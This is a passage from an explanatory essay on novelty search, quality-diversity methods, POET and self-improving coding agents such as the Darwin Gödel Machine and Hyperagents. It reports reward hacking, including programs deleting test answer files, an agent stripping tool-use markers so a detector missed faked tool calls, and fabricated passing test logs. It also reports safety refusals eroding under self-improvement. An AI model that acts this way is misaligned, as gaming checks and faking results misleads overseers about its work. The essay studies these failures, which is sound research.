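| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

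In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. In the medium maze, it always succeeded but took about 56,000 trials on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty search.

A maze designed to mislead is a favourable test for novelty search, so Lehman and Stanley also tried a standard problem, teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.0 metres on average, and the best walked 13.7 metres. Selection for distance produced an average of 2.9 metres and a best of 6.8 metres. Early in a search, nearly every robot falls over. One that begins to swing its legs back and forth, as walking requires, may fall sooner than one that topples forwards, so selection for distance can discard it.

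Later experiments support the maze result but are less favorable to novelty search. In a very hard maze from *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), selection for closeness to the goal failed in all 100 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 85. But in one maze from *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), novelty search succeeded in only 14 of 50 runs, while another method that encourages candidates to diverge succeeded in 24.

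Rewarding a search for getting closer to a fixed target can therefore prevent it from reaching that target. How often this happens depends on the problem. In OneMax, each additional one brings the search closer to the best string, so following the score leads there. Lehman and Stanley expect deception to be more common for ambitious goals, because the intermediate steps are harder to predict. That is plausible, but solving mazes and making robots walk are not ambitious enough goals to test it.

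### What novelty search keeps fixed

Novelty search does have a criterion, despite the title *Abandoning Objectives*. People choose the formula for novelty, and it stays the same throughout a run, but the behaviours that score well change, as in Core War. If a robot made exact copies of itself that behaved identically, their novelty would soon fall to zero, because each copy's nearest neighbours would be the other copies. Harris's locked copies need a fitness that stays constant, so the convergence theorem does not cover novelty search, even though people control the formula completely.

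Novelty search also requires someone to decide what counts as different. Lehman and Stanley first compared robots by where they stopped, which also determines success in the maze. Recording 200 positions along each robot's path instead of only the last one made no significant difference. Dividing the maze into just 16 squares, and treating robots that stopped in the same square as identical, made the search about three times slower. But when they compared robots only by distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. By that measure, a robot in a dead end is the same as one on the right route if both are equally far from the goal.

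Novelty search can also struggle when the space of possible behaviours is large. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could wander into the empty area outside, where a slight change of direction took them somewhere new. Novelty search then rarely found the goal. Selection for closeness to the goal did no better, so the result does not favour a fixed target, but it suggests that novelty search depends on surroundings that prevent most easy kinds of novelty.

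Novelty search does not specifically favor improving a solution once it has found one. It can continue long after a robot has reached the goal, producing robots that stop in slightly different places. Lehman and Stanley admit that this would not impress a human observer, although the search would still be open-ended by their definition. They suggest using novelty search to find approximate solutions and an ordinary objective to refine them.

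### Pursuing many goals at once

Quality-diversity search combines novelty with pressure to improve. It divides possible behaviours into niches and keeps the best candidate found so far in each. A mutated copy of one candidate can take over another niche if it performs better there than the current candidate. A lineage that has stopped improving at one task may therefore be useful for another.

In an experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, researchers used a quality-diversity algorithm called MAP-Elites to evolve a large stock of gaits for a six-legged robot, so that if it broke a leg it could quickly find a gait that still worked. Each niche was a combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and the algorithm kept the fastest gait in each. Five levels for each foot, for example, would give 5^6, or 15,625, niches. The researchers assumed that the niche in which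 no foot ever touched the ground would stay empty, but a robot evolved that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

The Innovation Engine, another quality-diversity system, evolved pictures. Each niche was a category of object, and an image-recognition network scored how well a picture fitted the category. According to *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), successful pictures often had ancestors in seemingly unrelated categories. A search that selected only for the final category would probably have discarded those ancestors.

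These systems drop the single target but keep a fixed standard of quality, such as speed or the network's rating, and a fixed set of niches. Once the search has filled the niches with good candidates, it has little left to do.

### Systems that invent their own tasks

One way to avoid running out of niches is to let the problems evolve too. In a system called minimal criterion coevolution, mazes evolve alongside the robots that try to solve them. A robot may reproduce if it can solve at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one robot can solve it. The mazes became more complex even though these rules stayed fixed. But the system didn't reward robots for getting better at a maze they could already solve. It also rejected any maze that was slightly too hard for every current robot, even if a robot could have learned to solve it with a little training.

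POET deals with both problems by training its robots. It pairs obstacle courses with simulated two-legged walkers and proceeds as follows:

1. Start with flat ground and an untrained walker.
2. Train each walker on its own course.
3. At intervals, make altered copies of courses on which the walker scores at least 200, for example by widening a gap or raising a stump.
4. Keep a new course only if its initial walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, so that it is neither too hard nor too easy.
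5. At intervals, try walkers on one another's courses, and replace a course's walker if a visitor does better.

A walker solves a course if it reaches the end with a score of at least 230. When there are too many courses, POET removes the oldest.

To test whether this roundabout process was necessary, the researchers used the same learning algorithm to train new walkers directly on courses that POET had invented and solved. They made five attempts at each course, and the best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps. The walkers had learned to stop before a difficult obstacle, because they lost 100 points for falling and almost none for standing still. The score is another deceptive objective, because a walker must risk falling before it can learn to jump.

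In a more demanding comparison, the researchers gave each new walker a sequence of courses that gradually approached the target, with as much training as POET had used to solve that target. This often worked for the easiest group of POET's courses, but the walkers fell well short on the harder ones, so gradually increasing the difficulty toward the target was not enough. POET's walkers had also been able to move between branches, bringing skills learned on one kind of course to another.

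The comparison favours POET, however, because every target was a course that POET had already solved rather than one chosen beforehand. An engineer who needs a robot to cross one particular gap might wait a long time before POET produces anything similar. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* acknowledges that this makes open-ended methods hard to compare statistically. *Enhanced POET* (2020) adds that the original system still had trouble balancing creativity with optimization.

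POET's goals change, but only within limits that people set. The reward function and the thresholds of 50, 200 and 300 stay the same. Courses can vary only in their stumps, gaps, steps and roughness, each with a maximum value, so POET could never produce a course that required swimming. The POET researchers argue that a truly open-ended system would eventually have to change the reward function too, because no amount of competition at a fixed task such as Go will produce an AI that writes poetry. Their experiment does not test this claim, since its reward function never changes.

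In a larger space of tasks, it is harder to decide which new ones are worth trying. Collecting eleven stones is a new task for an agent that has collected ten, but not an interesting one. A system called OMNI looks for tasks that the agent is ready to learn and that a language model classes as interestingly different from those the agent has already mastered. A model trained on human writing can approximate what people find interesting, which nobody has managed to put into a formula. If the model stays unchanged during the search, it serves as a fixed higher-level criterion, much like the held-out labels that the Red Queen Gödel Machine uses to choose evaluators.

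A language model's judgments of what is interesting are much harder to inspect than POET's thresholds. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, warn that these judgments may differ from people's, or that the search may get stuck among a narrow set of results. People may not notice if the results are complex enough. Replacing a formula with a language model makes the search more flexible, but the people running it know less about what they are selecting for.

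### High scores for the wrong reasons

Deception leaves a search with poor candidates and low scores, so the engineer knows that something is wrong. An evaluation exploit is harder to notice because the scores are excellent.

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolution. It makes altered versions of a program, runs them on tests written by people, and gives more offspring to the versions that pass more tests. The scoring rule is fixed, and the score is bounded because a program can at most pass every test. The collection of anecdotes by Lehman and colleagues, which also includes Ofria's Avida experiment, describes three ways programs satisfied GenProg's evaluation while remaining broken.

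In one case, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory wanted to repair a sorting program. Their tests checked whether the numbers in its output were in order. A version evolved that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order.

In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores. One program had deleted the files, and the test, as the researchers had written it, gave full marks when the files were missing. Competing programs got full marks too, so the scores no longer distinguished repaired programs from broken ones.

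Another fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use. Programs evolved that slept forever, using none.

The program that returned an empty list and the programs that slept exploited rules that worked exactly as written. The deleted files are a bigger problem for the idea that a fixed criterion keeps software under control, because a program removed the correct answers even though nobody had changed the instruction to compare output with them. To keep a criterion fixed in practice, developers must protect the rule and every file it depends on. This is easy in OneMax, where strings cannot do anything, and harder for coding agents that need to edit files to do their work.

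Improving a fitness criterion can also open a new exploit. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some scored well by being tall towers that never moved. Krcah then changed the score to how high the block that started closest to the ground rose during the test. Creatures evolved with a heavy head on top of a long, thin pole. They fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, which improved their scores almost tenfold without any jumping.

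Evolution can also exploit flaws in simulated physics. Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but almost perfect solutions appeared at once. They applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which the simulator treated as no strain on the aircraft or the pilot. In a project to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the best-scoring solution put every atom at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, got a result that broke a different physical law, and ended the collaboration.

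Some unexpected solutions are useful. The robot that walked on its elbows and Krcah's falling creatures both satisfied their scores in ways nobody had foreseen, but the robot's designers were delighted. The falling creatures were an exploit because they weren't what the researchers wanted, which the score did not fully express. A rule that blocked all unexpected solutions would also block the useful ones.

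Like the Avida anecdote, these stories show how exploits happen but not how often. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, writes that nearly everyone who works with evolutionary search has encountered such exploits, but that they happen while researchers are still preparing an experiment and usually go unreported.

According to Lehman, researchers usually deal with an exploit by changing the fitness function and running the search again, sometimes several times. In these cases, control required a criterion that was fixed for the programs but not for the researchers, who could stop the search, look at what had evolved and change the criterion. If they had been unable to change it, the exploits would have remained.

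Trial and error is acceptable in a simulation, where a failed run wastes only time. With real robots, as Lehman points out, even a perfect fitness function does not make the search safe. A penalty for breaking a vase lowers a robot's fitness only after it has broken one. And a mutated copy of a safe control program may not be safe.

### Is open-ended search harder to control?

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that open-ended search makes these problems worse because designers influence its results less directly. They distinguish between what the designer ideally wants, the explicit incentives that drive the search, and the goals of any agents that the search produces. In an ordinary search, the incentive is close to the ideal, as when a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the incentive is more like a guess about which conditions will eventually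 lead to something good. For example, a designer might reward survival and reproduction, as biological evolution does, in the hope of producing intelligence. The resulting agents may then have goals that match neither the reward nor the designer's hopes, just as people evolved under selection for reproduction but want food and sex, and use birth control.

Sheth and colleagues make a more formal argument from Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, under which an observer who stops learning finds later results increasingly hard to predict. If the observer's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to what happens, a loss of 1 means the observer gave the result a 37 percent chance, and a loss of 3 means a 5 percent chance. Sheth and colleagues conclude that people cannot tell in advance whether later results will be safe. A system that makes scientific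 discoveries might one day produce the recipe for a dangerous virus, which nobody could have predicted when they switched it on.

The growing unpredictability follows from the definition, but the conclusion about safety needs a further assumption. People can know that a result will lack some dangerous property even when they cannot predict the result itself. Nobody can say where the next robot in a novelty search will stop, but if the maze has solid outer walls, the robot will stop inside them. The definition also requires that observers who keep studying the system get better at predicting it. Unpredictability is therefore mainly a problem for safety checks that people carry out only once. Sheth and colleagues similarly warn that a test of an evolving system may soon be out of date.

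Search with a fixed objective can also be hard to predict. Krcah could have predicted that jumping scores would rise, but not that creatures would evolve to fall on their heads.

Ecoffet and colleagues do not think that tying an agent closely to a fixed objective is always safer, because a very capable agent that pursues a slightly wrong objective without restraint could be disastrous. They note that much of what people value, such as justice and art, came from pursuing ends other than reproduction, and suggest that it might be good for artificial agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them. That would depend on the agents' new goals being good, and open-ended search alone gives no reason to expect that.

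In the experiments with novelty search, quality-diversity search and POET, an outer program made every copy, and the researcher could stop that program at any time. So none of these experiments was an ecosystem scenario.

### Does control cost creativity?

Even if people could control an open-ended search, they might have to give up some of what makes it useful. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two imaginary societies that are trying to develop the same technology. One lets scientists study whatever they like and publish everything. The other has a central agency that assigns research and restricts what scientists may share. The free society will probably make more discoveries, including some better left unpublished, such as new weapons. Sheth and colleagues propose an "impossible triangle", in which no open-ended system can have speed, novelty and safety at once.

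Neither paper tests the trade-off experimentally, though a version of the triangle is plausible. If people can check 100 results a day and a system produces 1,000, they must either slow it down or leave 900 unchecked, and unfamiliar results will take longer to check. This problem comes from limited capacity for checking, so it would affect any fast system whose results needed inspection, including one with a fixed objective. It would become less severe if checking became easier.

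The maze experiments give some mixed evidence on whether constraints reduce creativity. Selecting robots for closeness to the goal greatly hindered the search, solving the hard maze in 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search solved it in 39. POET's comparisons suggest a similar effect. But limiting where the robots could go helped. Novelty search nearly always found the goal with the outer walls in place, and succeeded in 5 of 100 runs with two of them removed. The walls forced robots to learn to steer around obstacles to reach anywhere new.

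This result depends on measuring creativity by whether the search finds something useful. If one counted different stopping points instead, the open maze might well score higher. But when the aim is useful discoveries, a target and a boundary are very different constraints, and the experiments show harm only from the target. Lehman and Stanley suggest using boundaries deliberately, by rewarding novelty only among candidates that meet a minimum standard. That standard could include a safety rule. Sheth and colleagues accept that a system with firm rules can still explore everything the rules allow and remain open-ended, which makes their triangle look more like a matter of degree than an impossibility.

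Human guidance need not reduce creativity either. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes a method in which people help choose which candidates reproduce, and tests it on a deceptive maze. Ecoffet and colleagues cite a later experiment of this kind in which human input made the search more efficient. But people tire quickly of such work, so it is uncertain how far the method can scale.

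The maze's walls are simple, complete and impossible for the robot to break. Nobody knows how to draw an equally reliable boundary around "dangerous discoveries", so the maze is a poor model of a dangerous system in this respect. A rule that is too narrow would miss some of these discoveries, while one that is too broad would exclude useful results and could bring back the loss of creativity that the walls avoided.

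These experiments also did not measure how many harmful candidates a search tries before finding a useful one. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a simple benchmark that would measure this. A novelty search has to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. Running it with stricter and looser safeguards would show how much novelty the search loses with each reduction in crashes. Ecoffet and colleagues consider the existing evidence too inconclusive to say whether people can have both creativity and control.

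## Tests of AI agents that rewrite their own code

In novelty search, POET and GenProg, people wrote the procedure that made new candidates, and no candidate could change it. More recently, researchers have tested systems in which each candidate is a coding agent that also writes its successor. A better agent may then write better successors, whereas a robot's ability to cross a maze does not help design the next robot.

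These agents run on large language models. Most of the systems below leave the model unchanged and change the code around it, called the harness. The harness includes the prompts, the tools the model can call, its memory, and the order in which it tries things.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would change its code only after proving that the change was worthwhile. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a system that makes the change first and tests it afterwards. It begins with one agent, built on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has a tool for running commands and another for viewing files and overwriting them. The search runs for 80 rounds. On SWE-bench, one of the two benchmarks, a round goes as follows:

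1. Choose a parent from the archive, which at first holds only the starting agent.
2. Show a second model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed. This model proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
3. Have the parent carry out the request on its own code. The result is the child.
4. Test the child on 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more. If it then ranks among the best, test it on a further 140.
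5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Otherwise, discard it.

For an agent that solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children, the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. Once it has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as a childless agent that solves a fifth of its tasks. The search can therefore return to lines that looked unpromising, which matters if the score is deceptive. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored lower than their parents. Storing every working version also protects improvements from later mistakes, much as Harris's locked copies do.

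SWE-bench consists of real problems from Python projects, and solving one may require edits to several files. The starting agent solved 20.0 percent of the tasks in the test subset, and the best agent solved 50.0 percent. Polyglot, the other benchmark, has exercises in several programming languages that mostly involve a single file. The success rate on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent when a different model, o3-mini, attempted the tasks. The gains came from changes that a human programmer might make. Agents became able to view particular lines of a file, replace a single passage, make several attempts at a task and pick the best, and take earlier failures into account.

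Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The Polyglot figures here come from a subset of the tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always uses the highest-scoring agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the biggest difference. Without it, the system improved by 3 points on SWE-bench and not at all on Polyglot. Self-modification mattered too, but less. When the unimproved starting agent made all the changes, the system still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. Roughly two fifths of the improvement therefore depended on agents becoming better at changing agents. On SWE-bench, 51 percent of the full system's children could still edit code, compared with 33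 percent when the starting agent made every change, which also suggests that the agents became better at making changes.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the versions ran for the same number of rounds but at different costs. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000, so some of the advantage may come from the extra spending. Luck is a less likely explanation, at least on the much cheaper Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

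An agent in this system can rewrite all of its own Python code. It cannot change the language model, the instructions given to o1, the rules for the archive and for choosing parents, or the benchmark. In step 2, o1 also sees the hidden tests for the failed task, so it could have leaked the answers by suggesting that the agent hard-code them. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and the modified code and found no sign of this.

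### A perfect score from removing the markers

The researchers did find an exploit in a smaller experiment that used a different score. In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a command and its result as text instead of running the command. In one case it reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, although no test had run. The false report became part of the text the agent worked from, so the agent continued as if its code had passed. Sakana AI, which developed the system with researchers at the University of British Columbia, describes a faked test log like this in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* as a case of the system hacking its reward function. It says the team then asked the system to fix the problem.

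The team scored each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, an agent could get one point for avoiding invented tool use and, if it earned that point, up to one more for using tools throughout. The highest possible average was 2. To detect invented tool use, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to its records whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in text the model had written, the model was imitating a tool call.

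Two agents stood out over 150 rounds. One scored 1.67, partly by deleting claims about tools from the model's text when no tool had run. The other scored 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers and recorded tool use in a different format, so the detector found nothing even though the model could still invent tool results.

The agent's instructions prohibited changing the markers. A comment in the new code describes the change as a move to a "structured format", which looks like ordinary tidying. The record does not show whether the model was trying to cheat, but selection would have favoured the change either way.

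Nobody had altered the scoring function, and the agent could not see it while modifying itself. Zhang and colleagues found that exploits were more common when agents could see the function. But the function searched for markers produced by code that the agent could change. GenProg's tests had the same weakness, since the evolving programs could delete the correct answers. The researchers could have prevented this particular exploit by recording each tool call with code outside the agent's reach.

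The researchers noticed because the archive records every change along each line of descent, so they could read what the agent had done. The score would have misled them, because this agent scored higher than the one that had partly solved the problem. According to Sakana AI, the markers disappeared in more than one case. Reading the changes is practical with 150 agents whose code people can follow, but becomes harder as the number of agents or the complexity of their code grows.

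### AlphaEvolve and AIDE²

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, evolves programs but does not rewrite itself. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a programmer supplies instructions, a first version of the code and an evaluator. Language models propose changes, the evaluator scores the results, and the next round builds on the best correct programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the evaluator the fitness function and says the user typically provides it.

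Providing a good evaluator can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions. As with Krcah's jumping creatures, people stayed in control by revising the criterion between runs. The need for an evaluator also limits where the method works. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) observes that it suits algorithms, proofs and code, which can be checked automatically. AlphaEvolve's uses include making language model training more efficient. This could eventually improve the models that AlphaEvolve runs on, but only if engineers adopt the results and train new models.

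AIDE², described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to improving itself. It applies evolutionary search to a research agent, a program that repeatedly edits code to improve a measurable result. In an inner loop, the agent works on a set of tasks within a fixed dollar budget, guided by a public score. It then submits one solution per task, which the system grades on private data. In an outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades and rewrites the research agent's code. The system keeps the rewrite only if the average private grade improves.

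In one eight-day run, the second agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 achieved by a research agent that the company's staff had developed over two years. In two other complete runs, the system accepted only two rewrites and four rewrites, respectively.

In the main run, a human-made agent that never changed did the rewriting. Each accepted version became the next code to edit, but it did not take over the editing. Srikanth and colleagues used what they call the ignition test to examine whether an evolved agent should take over. Improvement could speed itself up only if evolved agents were better at producing successors than the agent that produced them. The researchers put an evolved agent in charge of three runs of 50 steps and the human-made agent in charge of three more. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782,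 respectively. The evolved agent got close to its final level in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the researchers consider the result inconclusive because there were so few runs.

AIDE² also provides some evidence that exploits need not multiply under a fixed score. The researchers tested agents on writing faster code for graphics chips, a kind of task that the search had never used. Each agent first optimized a piece of code for its speed in isolation. The researchers then inserted the code into the training of a real neural network to see whether it still helped. The starting agent's gains failed this check in 55 percent of 38 cases, compared with 32 percent for the final agent and 39 percent for the human-made agent.

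A fall from about 21 cases to 12 is encouraging but imprecise, and the experiment does not show which rewrites caused it. Hiding the private data is a plausible reason. An agent that exploited the public score would often have done badly on the private one, so selection favoured agents that avoided this. The final agent includes a reminder in every coding prompt that a private score will decide the result. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's marker experiment, by contrast, the agents that removed the markers were not penalised for it.

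One accepted change concerned the evaluation itself. A scoring script failed completely whenever a single test case failed, and the final agent added a patch to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues describe the patch as a repair of a broken evaluation rather than an exploit, which seems right. But the selection rule could not distinguish a repair from an exploit, since either could raise the grade. The patch may account for some of the increase in the grade, although it would not explain the agent's results on other benchmarks.

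### Letting the improvement procedure change

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter the instructions o1 followed when looking for improvements. It also relied on the assumption that an agent better at programming tasks is also better at modifying itself. This is reasonable for programming, but an agent that evolved to write better poetry would not necessarily become better at editing its own code.

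In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) remove the fixed instructions and so no longer need the assumption. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts: a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that edits the program, including its own code. The first meta agent receives little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code. On the full Polyglot benchmark, this system improved from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, about as much as the earlier one.

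The researchers then evolved hyperagents on two other tasks at once. In one, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the other, it writes the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk forward during evolution and raise its body as high as possible in the final test. The table gives the median scores over five runs on tasks reserved for the final test.

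| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.372 |
| First meta agent makes every change | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customized by people | 0.59 | 0.348 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning the right format. Hyperagents, which let the procedure evolve, did about as well as the customized Darwin Gödel Machine, whose procedure people adapted to each domain. The difference between the two was not statistically significant.

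A transfer test gives more direct evidence that the procedure itself had improved. The researchers gave hyperagents from these runs a new task, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. They froze each meta agent and let it make 50 attempts at building a good grader. The evolved meta agents achieved a median gain of 0.63, compared with 0 for the first one. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.62, and transferring only the task agent gave 0.10. The evolved meta agents had developed general methods, such as recording scores and notes on why earlier changes had failed. For example, after one version began accepting 94 percent of papers, the meta agent wrote that the cause was an earlier correction that had gone too far.

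Earlier experience made early progress faster, but this advantage mostly disappeared over a longer run. When the meta agents could keep changing, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.64 after 200 rounds and those without it reached 0.61, which is not a significant difference.

Several related systems change different parts of the process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups hyperagents with Gödel Agent, which can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by the success of its descendants as a group. That measure is similar to Harris's lineage exponent because it counts an agent's successors as well as its own work.

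| System | What it may alter | What people keep fixed | Who sets the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Programs that solve the user's problem | The evaluator during a run | The user |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, prompts and workflow | Language model, diagnosis step, choice of parents | Researchers, by choosing a benchmark |
| AIDE² | The research agent's search method, prompts and memory | Language models, rewriting agent, acceptance rule | Researchers, using private data |
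| Hyperagents | All of the above kinds of agent code, and the procedure for changing it | Language model, tasks, evaluator and, in the main runs, choice of parents | Researchers, using benchmarks and past human decisions |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The agent's code and the evaluator | Held-out labels for judging evaluators | The current evaluator, subject to those labels |

### Has any system changed its own final criterion?

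No system in the table has replaced the standard its researchers use for their final evaluation. The Red Queen Gödel Machine goes furthest in changing its evaluator, but it is still judged against labels it cannot change. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the hyperagents from changing their evaluator, to prevent gaming and keep runs comparable.

A side experiment did loosen a different part of selection by letting hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. At each step, the newest agent in the archive applied its own version of the rule. This counts as changing the fitness function, because the rule determines how many descendants each agent gets. In all five runs, the agents replaced random choice with well-known methods that balance choosing high scorers against trying neglected candidates, although an agent could in principle have chosen only itself.

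| Rule for choosing parents | Average test score |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.428 |
| Agents may rewrite it | 0.491 |
| Written by the researchers | 0.532 |

The differences are not statistically significant, so the experiment cannot establish whether the agents' rules helped. It is more interesting as a small test of whether a mutable fitness function must go wrong quickly. The function did not do so in these runs, probably because, unlike random mutations, the changes were written by a language model to improve benchmark scores that the agents could see.

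However, five runs are weak evidence about what would happen over a long time. If an agent's rule happened to favour its own descendants, the next agent would probably be a descendant with the same rule, and would apply it again. Such a rule would tend to persist even if it did not improve the benchmark score. The researchers would still use the benchmark to choose the best agent at the end, but the search would have given them fewer good agents to choose from.

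The two changes that came closest to the criterion, removing the markers and patching the scoring script, were unplanned. In both cases the agent changed how a measurement worked but not what the researchers wanted to measure.

Researchers also controlled copying in these experiments. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, an outer program stored each new version and ran it in an isolated environment, with time limits and restricted network access. An agent could write a successor but not run it elsewhere.

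### How far the gains carry over

Improvements evolved on one benchmark usually shrink on another but do not disappear, which suggests that evolution did not merely fit the agents to the first benchmark. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, compared with 14.2 percent for the starting agent and 30.7 percent for the best agent from the Polyglot run. The best Polyglot agent showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5 percent compared with the starting agent's 20.0 percent.

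Replacing the language model gives similarly mixed results. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran the code that had evolved on SWE-bench, it solved 59.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 19.0 percent with the starting code. With o3-mini the rate rose from 23.0 to 33.0 percent. But the code that had evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini barely helped other models:

| Model | Starting code on Polyglot | Evolved code on Polyglot |
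|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues cite these figures too as evidence that the improvements generalize. But a gain of just over one point suggests that much of the evolved code made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models did not share. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that better models may make some of the surrounding code unnecessary, though they expect tools and external memory to remain useful.

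AIDE² provides the broadest test. Its final agent matched or beat the human-made one on four benchmarks that were not used in selection. Three involved familiar tasks, such as machine learning and optimization puzzles. The fourth, improving the core of a physics-based weather model, was unlike anything in the search. Both evolved agents that the researchers tested on it found the same family of improvements in every run, while the starting agent and the human-made one found a comparable solution at most once in three runs.

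However, the version from step 47 did better than the final agent on the weather model and on one machine-learning benchmark. Selection used an average over many tasks, so a rewrite could be selected even if it made the agent worse at some of them.

Some of the evolved code also does nothing useful. The final agent has a rule meant to avoid choosing a solution that scored high by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the tests, it never changed the choice. They say the evolved agents are hard to interpret and that some parts may be left over from earlier steps. This makes it harder to supervise the system by reading its changes, which is how people caught the Darwin Gödel Machine's exploit.

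All these tests use tasks with a numerical score. Paper review comes closest to a task without an objective answer, but it is scored on agreement with past decisions, not on the quality of the review. The results therefore support the claim that evolved agents get better at optimizing a given measure, including an unfamiliar one. They provide much less evidence about work where the hard part is deciding what to measure.

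### Whether improvement levels off

In the settings Zhang and colleagues tried, hyperagents stopped improving within a few hundred rounds. AIDE² may have reached a similar limit. Its main run ended at a grade of 0.778, and the two sets of runs in the ignition test, which started from an agent partway through the main run, ended at averages of 0.780 and 0.782. These close scores suggest a ceiling, but 50 to 100 steps are too few to be sure.

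A ceiling could occur because the benchmark leaves little room for higher scores, the frozen language model cannot do better, or the search is stuck. These experiments do not distinguish between these causes. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the fixed tasks and evaluation are responsible, and suggest letting tasks, evaluators and search methods evolve as well, although they had kept the evaluation fixed partly for safety.

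Changing the model itself might also raise the limit on improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle rewrite the script that trains its language model, but its designers left this for later because of the computing it would require. Tests that change only the harness therefore cannot show how far an AI system could improve if it controlled its own training. *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement*, a review from November 2026, says it is still an open question whether self-improvement keeps compounding beyond bounded benchmarks such as those used to test AIDE².

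### Safety lost during self-improvement

An agent can improve at the task it is scored on while getting worse at something that isn't scored. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this misevolution when it leads to unintended or harmful behaviour. They looked for it in four things that a self-improving agent may change: its language model, memory, tools and workflow.

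The clearest result comes from a test of memory in SE-Agent, a coding agent. The agent solved SWE-bench tasks for three rounds and stored a summary of the strategies that worked. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its prompt.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Carried out the harmful request | 0.6% | 20.6% |

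Both tests used the same language model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, and nobody had tried to corrupt the memory. Advice on fixing software was enough to make the agent much less likely to refuse. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent with the stored strategies neither refused nor succeeded. SWE-bench rewards solving the problem, so a strategy that weakens refusals does not lower the score and can persist.

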